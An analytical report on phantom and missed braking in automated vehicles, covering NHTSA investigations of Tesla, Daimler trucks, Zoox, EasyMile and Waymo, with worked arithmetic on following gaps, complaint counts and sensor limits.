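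NHTSA concluded only that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition" to cameras alone, and it gave no rates for cars with and without radar. The timing of the complaints is weak evidence of a link between removing radar and phantom braking. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, NHTSA received 34 complaints in the 22 months before November 2021, although Tesla had been delivering camera-only cars for about six months by then. Complaints rose in November, days after Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars over a software fault that could cause phantom braking. Publicity from that recall could explain much of the rise, as could new software or the growing number of camera-only cars.

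One driver in the same article had repeated slowdowns in a 2021 Model S, a model that Tesla's May announcement did not cover. That car probably still had radar. If so, removing radar was not the only cause. A better test would compare Model 3s built in the months just before and just after Tesla removed radar, running the same software on similar roads. Tesla could do this, because model year 2021 probably includes cars with and without radar.

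Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that addressed the unexpected braking. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. This decline is consistent with a successful repair, but it was not immediate. NHTSA (2022) told Tesla in a letter of 4 May 2022 that it had received 758 complaints, more than twice as many as in mid-February, though some of these must have described older incidents. Later software may also have contributed to the decline, and some drivers may have stopped using cruise control and so had no more phantom braking to report. Marlin Myers, a Pennsylvania owner whose Model Y had slowed from around 70 to 40 mph roughly eight times since June 2021, told the Post that he had stopped using cruise control on his monthly trips to Philadelphia.

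NHTSA closed the case without any action by Tesla, mainly because reports had become rare and the agency saw a low hazard to drivers, since the cars had kept to their lanes and the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. According to the closing summary, the closure is not a finding that no safety defect exists, and the agency can take the matter up again.

### Bridges, signs and a steel plate

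NHTSA opened the truck investigation on 26 May 2023 after 18 complaints about automatic emergency braking (AEB). The investigation covered an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks of model years 2017 to 2022. According to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023), the braking ranged from a brief, partial application with little loss of speed to a full stop in the travel lane.

Several drivers quoted by Trucking Dive said the sudden braking happened as they approached bridges or overhead signs. One described sliding in the rain and nearly jackknifing on ice, with the trailer almost swinging round against the cab. Losing control like this endangers the driver even when no other vehicles are nearby.

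NHTSA's research centre also tested a Freightliner Cascadia by driving it towards a steel trench plate, the kind that road crews lay over holes in public roads and regulators use in false-alarm tests. The truck braked hard. Daimler objected that the plate was not representative of real-world driving. Since such plates are used on public roads, the objection can only be about how often a truck encounters one at speed.

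Two years later, Daimler Truck North America's *Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard* (2025), a letter to truck owners, warned that the same error might make the company's trucks brake on a bridge over Moser Farm Road near Louisville. Only the southbound side has the feature that triggers the error. Daimler advised drivers to avoid the bridge or else keep to the far-right lane, where braking seemed least likely, and to be ready to override the brakes in any other lane. The company asked Kentucky's transport authority to resolve the problem, and said that other makers' systems would probably react to the bridge too.

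An error tied to a place is harder to filter out than a random one. A persistence gate, which ignores detections that don't last for several frames, does little when a stretch of road produces the same misleading signal continuously. An average rate per mile also understates how often the error affects a driver who takes that road every day.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed second stage of its investigations, on 23 October 2025. By then it had reviewed 347 reports, each about a different truck. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death, according to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025). The document's table is inconsistent about the death, listing one fatal incident but zero people killed. Daimler said that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by about 5 mph.

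The trucks carried either Daimler's own Detroit Assurance system or OnGuard, from the supplier Wabco. NHTSA found similar failure rates for versions 2.0, 4.0 and 5.0 of Detroit Assurance, so the two later versions apparently did not remove whatever causes its false alarms. It found a significantly lower rate of claims for OnGuard on the same models and model years.

Freightliner's service bulletin *Detroit Assurance 4.0 Software v20.05* (2021) describes a related fault that occurred after detection. Some Cascadias built between January 2017 and September 2019 braked correctly for a real obstacle but could then continue to a complete stop after it had moved away. If the old software responded to false alarms in the same way, one lasting a fraction of a second could have stopped a truck on the highway. The new software cancels the braking as soon as the system no longer detects the obstacle.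 This limits the effect of a brief false alarm, but the brakes might now release if the system momentarily fails to detect an obstacle that is still there. Freightliner offered the update to customers who described the problem, so some trucks may have kept the old behaviour.

How much of this braking involves learned models is unclear. Tesla says that its cars use neural networks. Heavy Duty Trucking describes Detroit Assurance as a radar-based system that can track up to 40 targets at a distance of 660 feet (about 200 metres), and Freightliner's bulletin mentions a "video radar unit", which suggests that version 4.0 combines radar with a camera. Neither source explains whether a trained model or a set of hand-written rules decides which radar echoes are obstacles. Hand-written rules can do this, and many older systems use them. Bridges and steel plates are a familiar problem for radar, because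 many automotive radars measure height poorly and can mistake metal above the road or flat on it for a stationary vehicle. The truck case is good evidence that production AEB systems brake when nothing is in the way, but it may not be much evidence about learned detectors.

The investigation was still open in mid-2026. NHTSA sent Daimler a long list of questions on 27 April, and on 27 May it extended to 13 July the deadline for answers about design, false-alarm prevention and causes, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA25006-01* (2026).

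### How much room the driver behind needs

Whether a needless slowdown causes a crash depends largely on the driver behind. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at the same speed when the one in front brakes for nothing. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second vehicle therefore goes through the same speeds as the first, but 1.5 seconds later, and the gap between them shrinks by at most

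gap lost = reaction time × speed lost

When a Tesla slows by 20 mph (8.9 m/s) and then recovers, the driver behind loses about 13 metres of following distance, or less if the Tesla speeds up again within 1.5 seconds. The driver behind a truck that brakes from 30 m/s (67 mph) to a full stop loses 45 metres.

A driver who follows one second behind at 30 m/s has a gap of 30 metres. The Tesla's slowdown reduces the gap to 17 metres, which may frighten the driver but doesn't cause a collision. If the same driver is behind the stopping truck and both vehicles brake at 6 m/s², the car hits the truck about four seconds after the truck starts to brake, at a closing speed of 9 m/s (20 mph). The detector may have made the same mistake in both cases.

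The calculation so far assumes that both vehicles brake equally hard. If the one in front decelerates at *a* and the one behind only at *b*, and the first holds its lower speed, then

gap lost = t × Δv + (Δv² / 2) × (1/b − 1/a)

where *t* is the reaction time and Δ*v* the speed lost. The extra term grows with the square of the speed lost, so it hardly matters for a short slowdown but adds a great deal in a full stop. The table uses a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a starting speed of 30 m/s. The last column is the shortest following time that avoids a collision when both vehicles brake equally hard.

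| Speed lost by the vehicle in front | Gap lost, both brake at 6 m/s² | Gap lost, follower brakes at only 4 m/s² | Shortest safe following time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 3 m | 4 m | 0.1 s |
| 20 mph | 13 m | 17 m | 0.4 to 0.5 s |
| 30 mph | 20 m | 28 m | 0.7 s |
| 67 mph (full stop) | 45 m | 83 m | 1.5 s |

The gap lost, shown in the second column, depends on how much speed the front vehicle loses, not on how sharply it brakes. Hard braking that slows the front vehicle by 10 mph leaves the driver behind with more room than moderate braking to a standstill. A distracted driver who takes three seconds to react loses twice the distance shown, or 27 metres when following the Tesla and 90 metres when following the truck.

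The arithmetic supports NHTSA's view that the typical Tesla slowdown was a low hazard, but someone following less than half a second behind could still have hit the car. For slowdowns like those Myers described, that limit rises to about 0.7 seconds. The arithmetic also shows that Daimler's defence and the list of crashes can both be accurate. If most false activations slow the truck by 5 mph, they shorten the gap by about three metres and almost nobody gets hurt. The danger comes from the few that continue to a full stop, which don't show up in an average over all activations.

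A truck stopped in a highway lane also endangers people who were far away when it braked. A driver who approaches at 30 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. If that driver does not realise in time that the truck is stationary, the collision can happen at close to full speed, and a car that hits a trailer from behind can slide underneath it.

This likely explains the difference between the two cases, but the public documents cannot confirm it. NHTSA has not published how much speed the trucks lost in the 24 crashes, how closely other vehicles were following, or whether another vehicle hit the truck from behind. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), the agency asked Daimler for each braking event's starting and ending speeds, duration and maximum deceleration.

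### What complaint counts can show

The number of complaints depends on how many people know they can complain. After the Washington Post published an article on Tesla's phantom braking in early February 2022, NHTSA received about 250 complaints in two weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, up from 107 in the previous three months. The weekly rate rose about fifteenfold. The cars cannot have become that much worse in two weeks, so most of the new complaints must have come from people who already had something to report.

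The truck case shows signs of the same effect. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11529518*, a copy of one owner's complaint, cites the agency's file number for the investigation, so the owner evidently knew about the case before filing. The complaint may still be true, since the truck had been to a dealer for repair and the braking had returned. But complaints that arrive after an investigation opens are partly a result of the investigation, and NHTSA does not verify them individually.

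The counts also don't give a rate, because neither company has published how many hours or miles people drove with the system active. Dividing by the number of vehicles is a poor substitute, because one Tesla can appear many times in the count, while each truck appears only once. Tesla's 25,900 incidents come to 3.7 per 100 cars, which is 27 times the 0.14 per 100 trucks from Daimler's 347 reports. NHTSA's closing summary also lists 3,547 unique Tesla identification numbers. If these cover all the incidents, about 0.5% of the cars produced a report, which is less than four times the truck figure.

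Even that comparison mixes two very different groups of people. A Tesla owner who dislikes the braking can complain to the company directly, while a truck driver often works for a fleet, which may not pass the problem on. Official complaints are a small part of the total for both companies. Tesla had about 22 times as many reports in its own records as NHTSA had received from owners, and Daimler had roughly ten times as many as NHTSA had received about its trucks.

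Comparisons within one investigation are more trustworthy. NHTSA compared Detroit Assurance with OnGuard on trucks of the same models and years, whose drivers probably do similar work and complain about equally often. One fleet's complaint contradicts the overall pattern. The fleet, which had more than 700 trucks, reported that its tractors with OnGuard had the most false braking and warnings, according to VehicleFlaws' *2019 FREIGHTLINER CASCADIA Forward Collision Avoidance Automatic Emergency Braking Problems*. It may have had more of those trucks, driven them on worse routes, or counted warning pulses that other owners did not report. NHTSA's comparison covers far more vehicles, but it is also based on claims, not braking events per mile.

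Crash counts have the opposite bias, because a fleet is much more likely to report a crash than a brief tap on the brakes. About 7% of the truck reports involve a crash, but the true share of false activations that end in one is probably far lower. Tesla owners should also have been especially likely to report a collision, which makes the absence of any more reassuring. If every reported slowdown had carried the same independent risk, finding no collisions in 25,900 would put that risk below about 1 in 8,600, with 95% confidence. Underreporting alone does not easily explain the difference from the trucks. Even if truck owners had reported only one in 75 of their harmless incidents, their full total would be similar to Tesla's and would still include 24 crashes.

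That low risk applies to a car with an attentive driver. Tesla drivers typically ended the braking themselves by pressing the accelerator, so its usual duration of one to three seconds may reflect their reactions as much as the software's behaviour. Suppose a car had already lost 20 mph and would have kept braking at 4 m/s² for another two seconds if nobody had intervened. It would have slowed by a further 8 m/s, and the driver behind would have lost another 12 metres of room. The same software might therefore have a worse record in a car without a driver.

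Overriding the braking may also be harder in the trucks. One driver in the VehicleFlaws collection described a Cascadia that stopped on an interstate about 100 yards before an overpass, and said the braking could not be overridden. NHTSA asked Daimler how far a driver has to press the accelerator to cancel the braking, and whether the driver must first release it completely. Lifting a foot off the pedal and pressing again takes time, and most people would not think to do it while the truck is braking and an alarm is sounding.

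The vehicles' own records could supply much of the information missing from the complaints. NHTSA asked Daimler for the system's required false-alarm rate, its detection thresholds and the way it handles false targets. Tesla had apparently already reviewed video of some incidents, because NHTSA's July 2024 letter refers to 148 clips "determined to be false positive slowdowns". For each clip, the agency requested the peak and average deceleration, the duration, and the speed before and after. These figures are enough to calculate how much each slowdown would have shortened the gap to a vehicle behind. The closing summary gives only the typical range from the complaints.

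## Zoox, 2024: hard braking for a collision that was not coming

The public documents on Tesla and Daimler don't show whether detection, prediction or response was at fault. Those on Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, come much closer to showing it. In April 2024, two Zoox test cars braked hard for a cyclist and a motorcyclist. Both riders were really there, but according to Zoox, neither required such hard braking. Each time, a motorcycle hit the back of the car.

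### Two crashes four days apart

Both cars were Toyota Highlanders fitted with Zoox's sensors and software, with a safety driver at the wheel. On 24 April, one braked during a slow right turn in the Las Vegas area. A motorcyclist behind it was accelerating, apparently to overtake, and hit its left rear corner. Zoox's crash report, republished as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), puts the speed at 2 mph and gives no reason for the braking. Zoox later explained in its recall filing that the software had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist next to the car.

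The second crash happened on 28 April in San Francisco, at 11th and Bryant streets, according to Hoodline (2024). The car had pulled away after the light turned green and was bearing right. A motorcyclist riding between the lanes came up fast behind it and crossed from its left side to its right. The car braked, the safety driver took over, and the motorcycle hit the car's right rear corner. Platform Aeronaut's copy of this report gives the speed as 7 mph. Zoox said the software had "incorrectly anticipated a collision".

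The injuries were minor. In the crash reports, the only motorcyclist hurt was the San Francisco rider, who had scraped hands, although Claims Journal reported injuries to "motorcyclists" in the plural. The Las Vegas rider reported no injury, but Zoox's safety driver later complained of lower back pain.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May. Its letter to the company, *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), notes that in both cases the front of the other road user was not ahead of the front of the Zoox car when the braking began. The software was therefore reacting to where the cyclist and the motorcyclist might go. This makes the braking especially hard for a driver behind to anticipate, because that driver cannot see the predicted path in the way they could see a child run into the road.

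A collision did follow in San Francisco, so the claim that no collision was coming depends on what would have happened if the car had kept rolling. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 7 mph stops in 0.8 seconds, after 1.2 metres. Half a second after stopping, it is nearly 3 metres behind where it would have been without braking. The motorcycle had crossed almost the full width of the car before it hit the far corner, so it might well have passed behind the car if the car had been a few metres further forward. This fits Zoox's account but doesn't prove it, because neither the crash report nor the filing gives the motorcycle's speed.

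### How a few centimetres become a hard stop

Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes perception software that classifies cars, pedestrians and cyclists and tracks their velocities and paths. A learned model then assigns probabilities to their possible future paths. According to The Robot Report, these forecasts usually reach about eight seconds ahead, and the system recalculates them every tenth of a second before passing them to the planner.

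Zoox has not published the numbers behind either crash, but a simplified example shows how such a forecast can go wrong. Suppose a car is pulling away from a light at 3 m/s. A cyclist is riding parallel to it at 5 m/s, 1.2 metres to its right, with the bike's front wheel 4 metres behind the car's front bumper. The cyclist will draw level with the bumper in two seconds. The software projects the cyclist's path at a constant speed and heading, and it predicts a conflict if the sideways gap when they draw level is less than half a metre.

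| Error in the estimate of the cyclist | Time until level | Predicted gap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 s | 1.20 m | no |
| Near edge 20 cm too close to the car | 2 s | 1.00 m | no |
| Heading 3° towards the car | 2 s | 0.68 m | no |
| Edge and heading both wrong | 2 s | 0.48 m | yes |
| Heading 3° off and speed 1 m/s too low | 4 s | 0.36 m | yes |

None of these errors is enough by itself. The speed error contributes indirectly, because a slower cyclist takes longer to draw level and so moves further along the wrong heading, closing the gap.

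A detector can easily misjudge a cyclist's heading by three degrees. If its estimate of the cyclist's position jumps 5 centimetres sideways in a tenth of a second, the cyclist appears to be moving sideways at 0.5 m/s. At a forward speed of 5 m/s, that is a heading error of almost six degrees. Spreading the same 5 centimetres over a full second of tracking reduces the error to about half a degree, but the software then takes longer to detect a real swerve. Averaging also works poorly when the estimated position drifts steadily in one direction. The emergency brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* groups lidar points into objects and tracks the centre of each group. As a car and a bicycle pass each other, the lidar picks up different parts of the bicycle, so that centre can shift even though the rider has not turned.

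How hard the car brakes then depends on where the software expects the paths to cross. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* calculates the required deceleration in the same way as the simulated emergency brake of Hiratsuka and colleagues, but with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and no safety gap. If the software expects the cyclist to cut across 5 metres ahead, a car travelling at 3 m/s needs to brake at only 1.1 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. If the crossing point is 2 metres ahead, the car needs to brake at 4.1 m/s², just above the 0.4 g level at which NHTSA asked Zoox to count braking events. Road users beside the car are already close to its path, so a false prediction about them leaves little room for gentle braking, even at jogging speed.

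The corridor-based design has two safeguards against this. It checks whether the object will still overlap the car's width when the car gets there, and it brakes only if the predicted conflict persists over several scans. A single jump in position therefore shouldn't stop the car. A steady drift could still pass both checks, and waiting for more scans leaves the car less time to respond if the cyclist really does turn.

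A gap in tracking can also lead to a bad prediction. In a driving system that *ADPerf* (2025) tested, an overloaded computer dropped frames, and the tracking software deleted any obstacle that went undetected for more than a second. When the obstacle reappeared, the software had no record of its earlier positions and predicted its path badly. The car kept replanning and eventually froze. In Tempe, Uber's software lost an obstacle's history because the obstacle's label changed, and as a result the car failed to brake.

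Choosing more cautious assumptions doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) compared several methods of judging danger on recorded vehicle movements. One method assumed worst-case behaviour and represented a vehicle as a single circle, and it raised an alarm in a scene that was not dangerous. This is unsurprising, because a circle large enough to cover a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide extends 1.5 metres beyond each side. Another method assumed that the other vehicle would hold its speed and heading, and it gave no alarm when a collision was already unavoidable.

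### Over-cautious or mistaken

According to Zoox's filing, as quoted in NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the software "may have reacted over-cautiously" when a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk and the car's light had just turned green. It "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision" when a motorcyclist or cyclist approached quickly from behind.

The second is a wrong prediction almost by definition, although a small detection error may have caused it. The first could be a wrong response to a reasonable prediction. Suppose the software correctly gives a cyclist at the kerb a 3% chance of riding into the lane. A planner that brakes at any chance above 1% will stop for every such cyclist, though 97 out of 100 would not have entered the lane. If a motorcycle close behind makes a needless stop eleven times as harmful, the threshold should rise to 10%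 and the car should drive on. Zoox has not published its probabilities or how it weighs the harm of each error, so outsiders cannot tell whether the forecast or the planner was at fault.

A system can also predict a false conflict because it lacks relevant information. In a test described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the open-source driving system Autoware slowed down while turning left on a green light. Its prediction software ignored traffic lights, so it forecast a conflict with other traffic. Zoox's system does take traffic lights into account, according to The Robot Report, so it probably did not make this mistake. Autoware also made the opposite error in a roundabout, where it had the right of way and did not react to an aggressive driver until that driver was in its path, which led to crashes.

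Cyclists do sometimes ride in front of cars when a light turns green. On 4 April 2025, three weeks after Zoox filed the recall, one of its cars was waiting at the same San Francisco junction with an electric bicycle beside it. Zoox (2025) reported to California's motor vehicle department that the cyclist set off before the light changed, rode straight ahead and then veered left into the car's path. The car braked hard but could not avoid contact. If the company's account is accurate, software that ignored cyclists beside the car would have made the crash worse.

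Four days later, a wrong prediction contributed to a crash in which a Zoox robotaxi slowed too little, rather than braking unnecessarily. The robotaxi was approaching a car that was edging out of a driveway in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) says that in such situations the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into the lane. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the robotaxi slowed and steered right to go around the car, but the car stopped and the two collided. Nobody was hurt. The robotaxi had relied on the other car to keep moving, and when it stopped, the robotaxi could no longer avoid the collision. A planner that allowed for both possibilities would have slowed enough to handle either.

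### Four collisions and a software update

NHTSA examined the times Zoox's software had braked hard and concluded that the company's vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused an injury. Two of the collisions happened in April 2024. The closing summary does not describe the other two, so it is unclear whether they had the same triggers.

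Zoox filed the recall on 13 March 2025, after it had finished the repair. The recall covered 258 vehicles, including robotaxis that ran similar software without a safety driver. Zoox had put temporary measures in place the day after each crash, then updated the test cars on 30 July 2024 and the robotaxis by 7 November. The company argued throughout that neither problem was a safety defect, because the situations were unlikely and the harm was low. It says it filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position" and for transparency. The known injuries were slight, but many unlikely situations can add up to a frequent problem as a fleet grows, and a motorcyclist who hits a stopping car at higher speed will suffer worse injuries than scraped hands.

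NHTSA closed the case on 31 March 2025, citing the recall and data from Zoox that showed the hard-braking incidents had been resolved. Zoox told the agency that neither problem had recurred since 28 April 2024 and that neither had ever occurred on its driverless robotaxis. The first three months of that period provide little evidence about the new software, because the test cars were still running the old version under temporary restrictions. Even if all four collisions happened within the 17 months for which NHTSA requested incidents, the old software would have averaged only about two in the remaining eight months, with roughly a one-in-seven chance of none.

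Hard-braking events are much more common than collisions and would give a stronger test. NHTSA asked for monthly counts of them and monthly miles driven, but its closing summary includes neither. The summary also does not report whether the updated cars still brake in time when a cyclist does turn in front of them. Braking too late is the obvious risk of making such software less cautious. Zoox has since filed another recall involving hard braking. In June 2026, a robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene and then braked, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2026). The report does not link this event to the earlier faults.

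### A shuttle that stopped because of its steering

Sudden braking can injure passengers even when nothing hits the vehicle. On 20 February 2020, a driverless shuttle built by the French company EasyMile stopped suddenly in Columbus, Ohio, while travelling at 7.1 mph. *EasyMile suspends tests following passenger injury* (Muir, 2020) reports that a passenger slipped from her seat to the floor and had to seek medical attention. Five days later, NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states (Insurance Journal, 2020).

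Smart Columbus (2020), the city programme that ran the shuttle, found that a slight deviation in the steering had triggered the braking, so the cause was not a detection error. Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that the deviation occurred as the shuttle pulled away from a stop and that it set off an internal safety mechanism. EasyMile called the braking "the safest response". It had earlier said, in a statement quoted in Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Suspends Columbus Autonomous Vehicle Pilot*, that its shuttles drive slowly because they can make sudden stops.

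Low speed protects people outside the shuttle much better than it protects those inside. A passenger without a seat belt slows down only as fast as friction with the seat allows. Suppose the shuttle brakes at 5 m/s² and friction can slow the passenger at only 3 m/s². If the shuttle stops in 1 metre, the passenger needs 1.7 metres and so slides 70 centimetres, which is more than the depth of most seats. A needless stop therefore does almost no harm in an empty warehouse robot but can injure someone in a shuttle moving at the same speed.

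NHTSA allowed the shuttles to carry passengers again in May 2020, with seat belts and extra safety instructions. Smart Columbus said its adjustments would reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them. Gentler braking would also help when nothing is close ahead. At 1.5 m/s², the shuttle would have stopped in 3.4 metres, and the passenger in this example would have stayed in her seat.

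## Waymo, 2022 to 2026: poles, chains, gates and closed lanes

The recall filings of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, mostly describe cars that drove into things they should have avoided or past things that should have stopped them, whereas Zoox's test cars braked for riders who were not in their way. Manufacturers must report safety defects to NHTSA in such filings, which briefly describe the fault, the events that revealed it and the repair. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, so it has often finished the repair before filing.

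### A pickup truck on tow

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car approached from behind in that travel lane and struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

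In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move. The fault could occur when a towed vehicle's rearmost wheels pointed to one side, which kept it at an angle and out of the tow truck's tracks.

The filing does not include the predicted path, but the geometry suggests how the forecast could have failed. The pickup's body lay diagonally across the lane line, with the hitched end in the turning lane. Most vehicles travel roughly along the line of their bodies. At 10 m/s, a vehicle angled 15° to the left moves about 5 metres left in two seconds, which would have taken the pickup out of the Waymo car's lane. A forecast that it would swing in behind the tow truck, as most trailers do, would also have cleared the lane. The pickup instead kept its angle and went straight on. As in Tempe, a few seconds of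 measured movement would have predicted the path better than an assumption about how such objects normally behave.

Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare, which is plausible. Two of its cars still hit the same towed truck, because every car in the fleet ran the same software and a second car in the same position was likely to repeat the first one's error. A second human driver might well have judged the truck correctly. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024, a month before it filed the recall.

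### The pole and its damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo eight days earlier. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, in which Waymo cars hit gates, chains or parked vehicles, or appeared to disobey traffic controls. The agency added the pole crash to the list. NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

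According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a car could hit a pole only if four things were true at once:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
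4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score in the filing. The name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A self-driving car in a city needs some such estimate because leaves, paper and plastic bags are common on streets. These objects are real, so a confidence score cannot screen them out, and a car that stopped for each one would be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

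The braking rule also works here if *p* is the probability that hitting the object would do damage. With a threshold of 1%, the car rightly drives through a plastic bag that the software rates at 0.1%, but it would also drive into a utility pole that the software rates at 0.5%.

Such an error is harder to notice than an ordinary miss. The software had detected the pole, so it would have passed a test that counted only undetected objects. More frames do not help if the score is low in all of them, and a second sensor may only confirm the presence of an object the software has already detected. Waymo has not explained the low score. The model may have had few examples of solid poles in the roadway, since they nearly always stand outside it.

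The other three conditions describe safeguards that would normally have compensated for the bad score. In an alley, the four failures are far from independent, because alleys often have no kerb, poles stand at the edge of the driving surface, a car that pulls over comes close to the poles, and there may be little else nearby to avoid. If the failures were independent and each happened in one case out of a hundred, all four would happen together once in a hundred million cases.

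Waymo repaired both the software and the map on all 672 cars by 6 June 2024. The new map puts a hard edge between poles and the driving surface, which keeps cars away from a pole regardless of the damage score the software gives it. This works only where the map is complete and current, so the car still depends on the software to avoid a newly installed utility pole.

### Why a chain is hard to detect

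Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo cars had 16 known collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, Waymo blames either how the software detected the barrier or how it responded to the detection, but does not give the number of collisions for each cause.

Thin objects are hard for lidar to detect because it samples the scene with separate laser beams. The table compares a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide with a chain 2 centimetres thick that hangs level across the road. The beams are assumed to be 0.2° apart horizontally and vertically, and each is treated as a thin line.

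| Distance | Gap between beams | Points on the person | Chance that a row of beams hits the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.7 cm | about 2,800 | 100% |
| 10 m | 3.5 cm | about 700 | 57% |
| 20 m | 7 cm | about 170 | 29% |
| 40 m | 14 cm | about 44 | 14% |

At 20 metres, the whole chain can hang between two rows of beams and return nothing. A sagging chain crosses several rows, but it produces a few scattered points rather than a solid shape. When a beam several centimetres wide hits the chain, most of the light continues to whatever is behind it, so a sensor that records only the strongest echo may detect the wall at the back of the car park instead of the chain.

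Cameras have a similar problem. In a camera with 30 pixels per degree, the chain is less than two pixels thick at 20 metres and less than one at 40. Many detectors shrink the image by a factor of eight or more as they process it, which can blend such a thin line into the background.

A gate made of bars or mesh is much larger, but it is mostly holes. If the bars fill a tenth of its area, nine beams out of ten pass through and measure the road beyond. Software that counts every beam's path as empty space then has nine measurements of open road for each one of the barrier. A filter that deletes isolated points to ignore rain or dust may also remove the few points that come from the gate.

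These limits probably do not explain all 16 collisions. A car at 5 m/s (18 km/h) can stop in 4.2 metres with moderate braking at 3 m/s², and at 5 metres the imaginary lidar hits the chain in every scan. Waymo's filing does not include the cars' speeds, but if they were moving at the speeds usual around car parks and driveways, their sensors probably recorded the barrier while there was still room to stop, and the software then discarded the points or classified them as harmless.

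The map may also have contributed. NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) how Waymo handles gated properties and traffic controls moved after the company has mapped an area. If a gate was open during mapping, the map shows a clear road. When the gate is later shut, the software has to give a handful of lidar points more weight than the map to detect it.

### A closed lane is not an object

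Waymo's freeway recall concerns cars entering closed construction zones, where there may be nothing to hit. One car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered an area with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes this behaviour to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

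Recognising a lane closure is a different task from detecting an obstacle. Cones on a freeway can stand many metres apart, so a car fits easily between them. Even when the detector locates every cone correctly, the planner may still find a clear path through the line. The software has to infer the closure from the pattern of cones and signs. If it fails, the car can drive harmlessly along an empty closed lane until it reaches the workers or machines farther along.

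The other cause is a wrong response. A planner compares the risks of the available paths, and on a freeway both braking hard and squeezing in beside a merging truck are dangerous. If the planner assigns a smaller penalty to crossing a line of cones than to either of these, it will steer the car between the cones. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" near a merge, according to The Washington Times (2026). His account fits this explanation but cannot show how the software compared the risks.

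Waymo's repair improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. This gives the software more time, but some slowdowns will be unnecessary, and slowing down on a freeway shortens the gap to the vehicle behind.

The same difficulty arose without any cones in November 2026, when police were holding back freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Even a detector that identified every patrol car correctly could have given the planner no reason to stay behind them.

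Waymo cars also responded wrongly to flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down, but did not always stop. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept it away. Better detection would not have saved this car if the software had already detected the water and kept driving slowly. Waymo's interim repair restricted driving in bad weather and updated the maps.

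### Whether the repairs held

A software update can reach thousands of cars within days, so it is a much faster repair than replacing parts. Results after Waymo's updates have been mixed.

| Problem | Repair | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | software, 7 November to 26 December 2024 | one collision on 11 December, during the rollout |
| Stopped school buses | software, 5 to 17 November 2025 | more incidents, including two in January 2026 |
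| Construction zones in Phoenix | temporary freeway limits and changes to operations, from April 2026 | seven entries in the Bay Area on 18 May |
| Freeway construction zones | software, 16 to 29 June 2026 | eight entries into closed lanes, 1 October to 6 November |
| Closed freeway lanes | software, 6 November 2026 | three more entries on 9 November |

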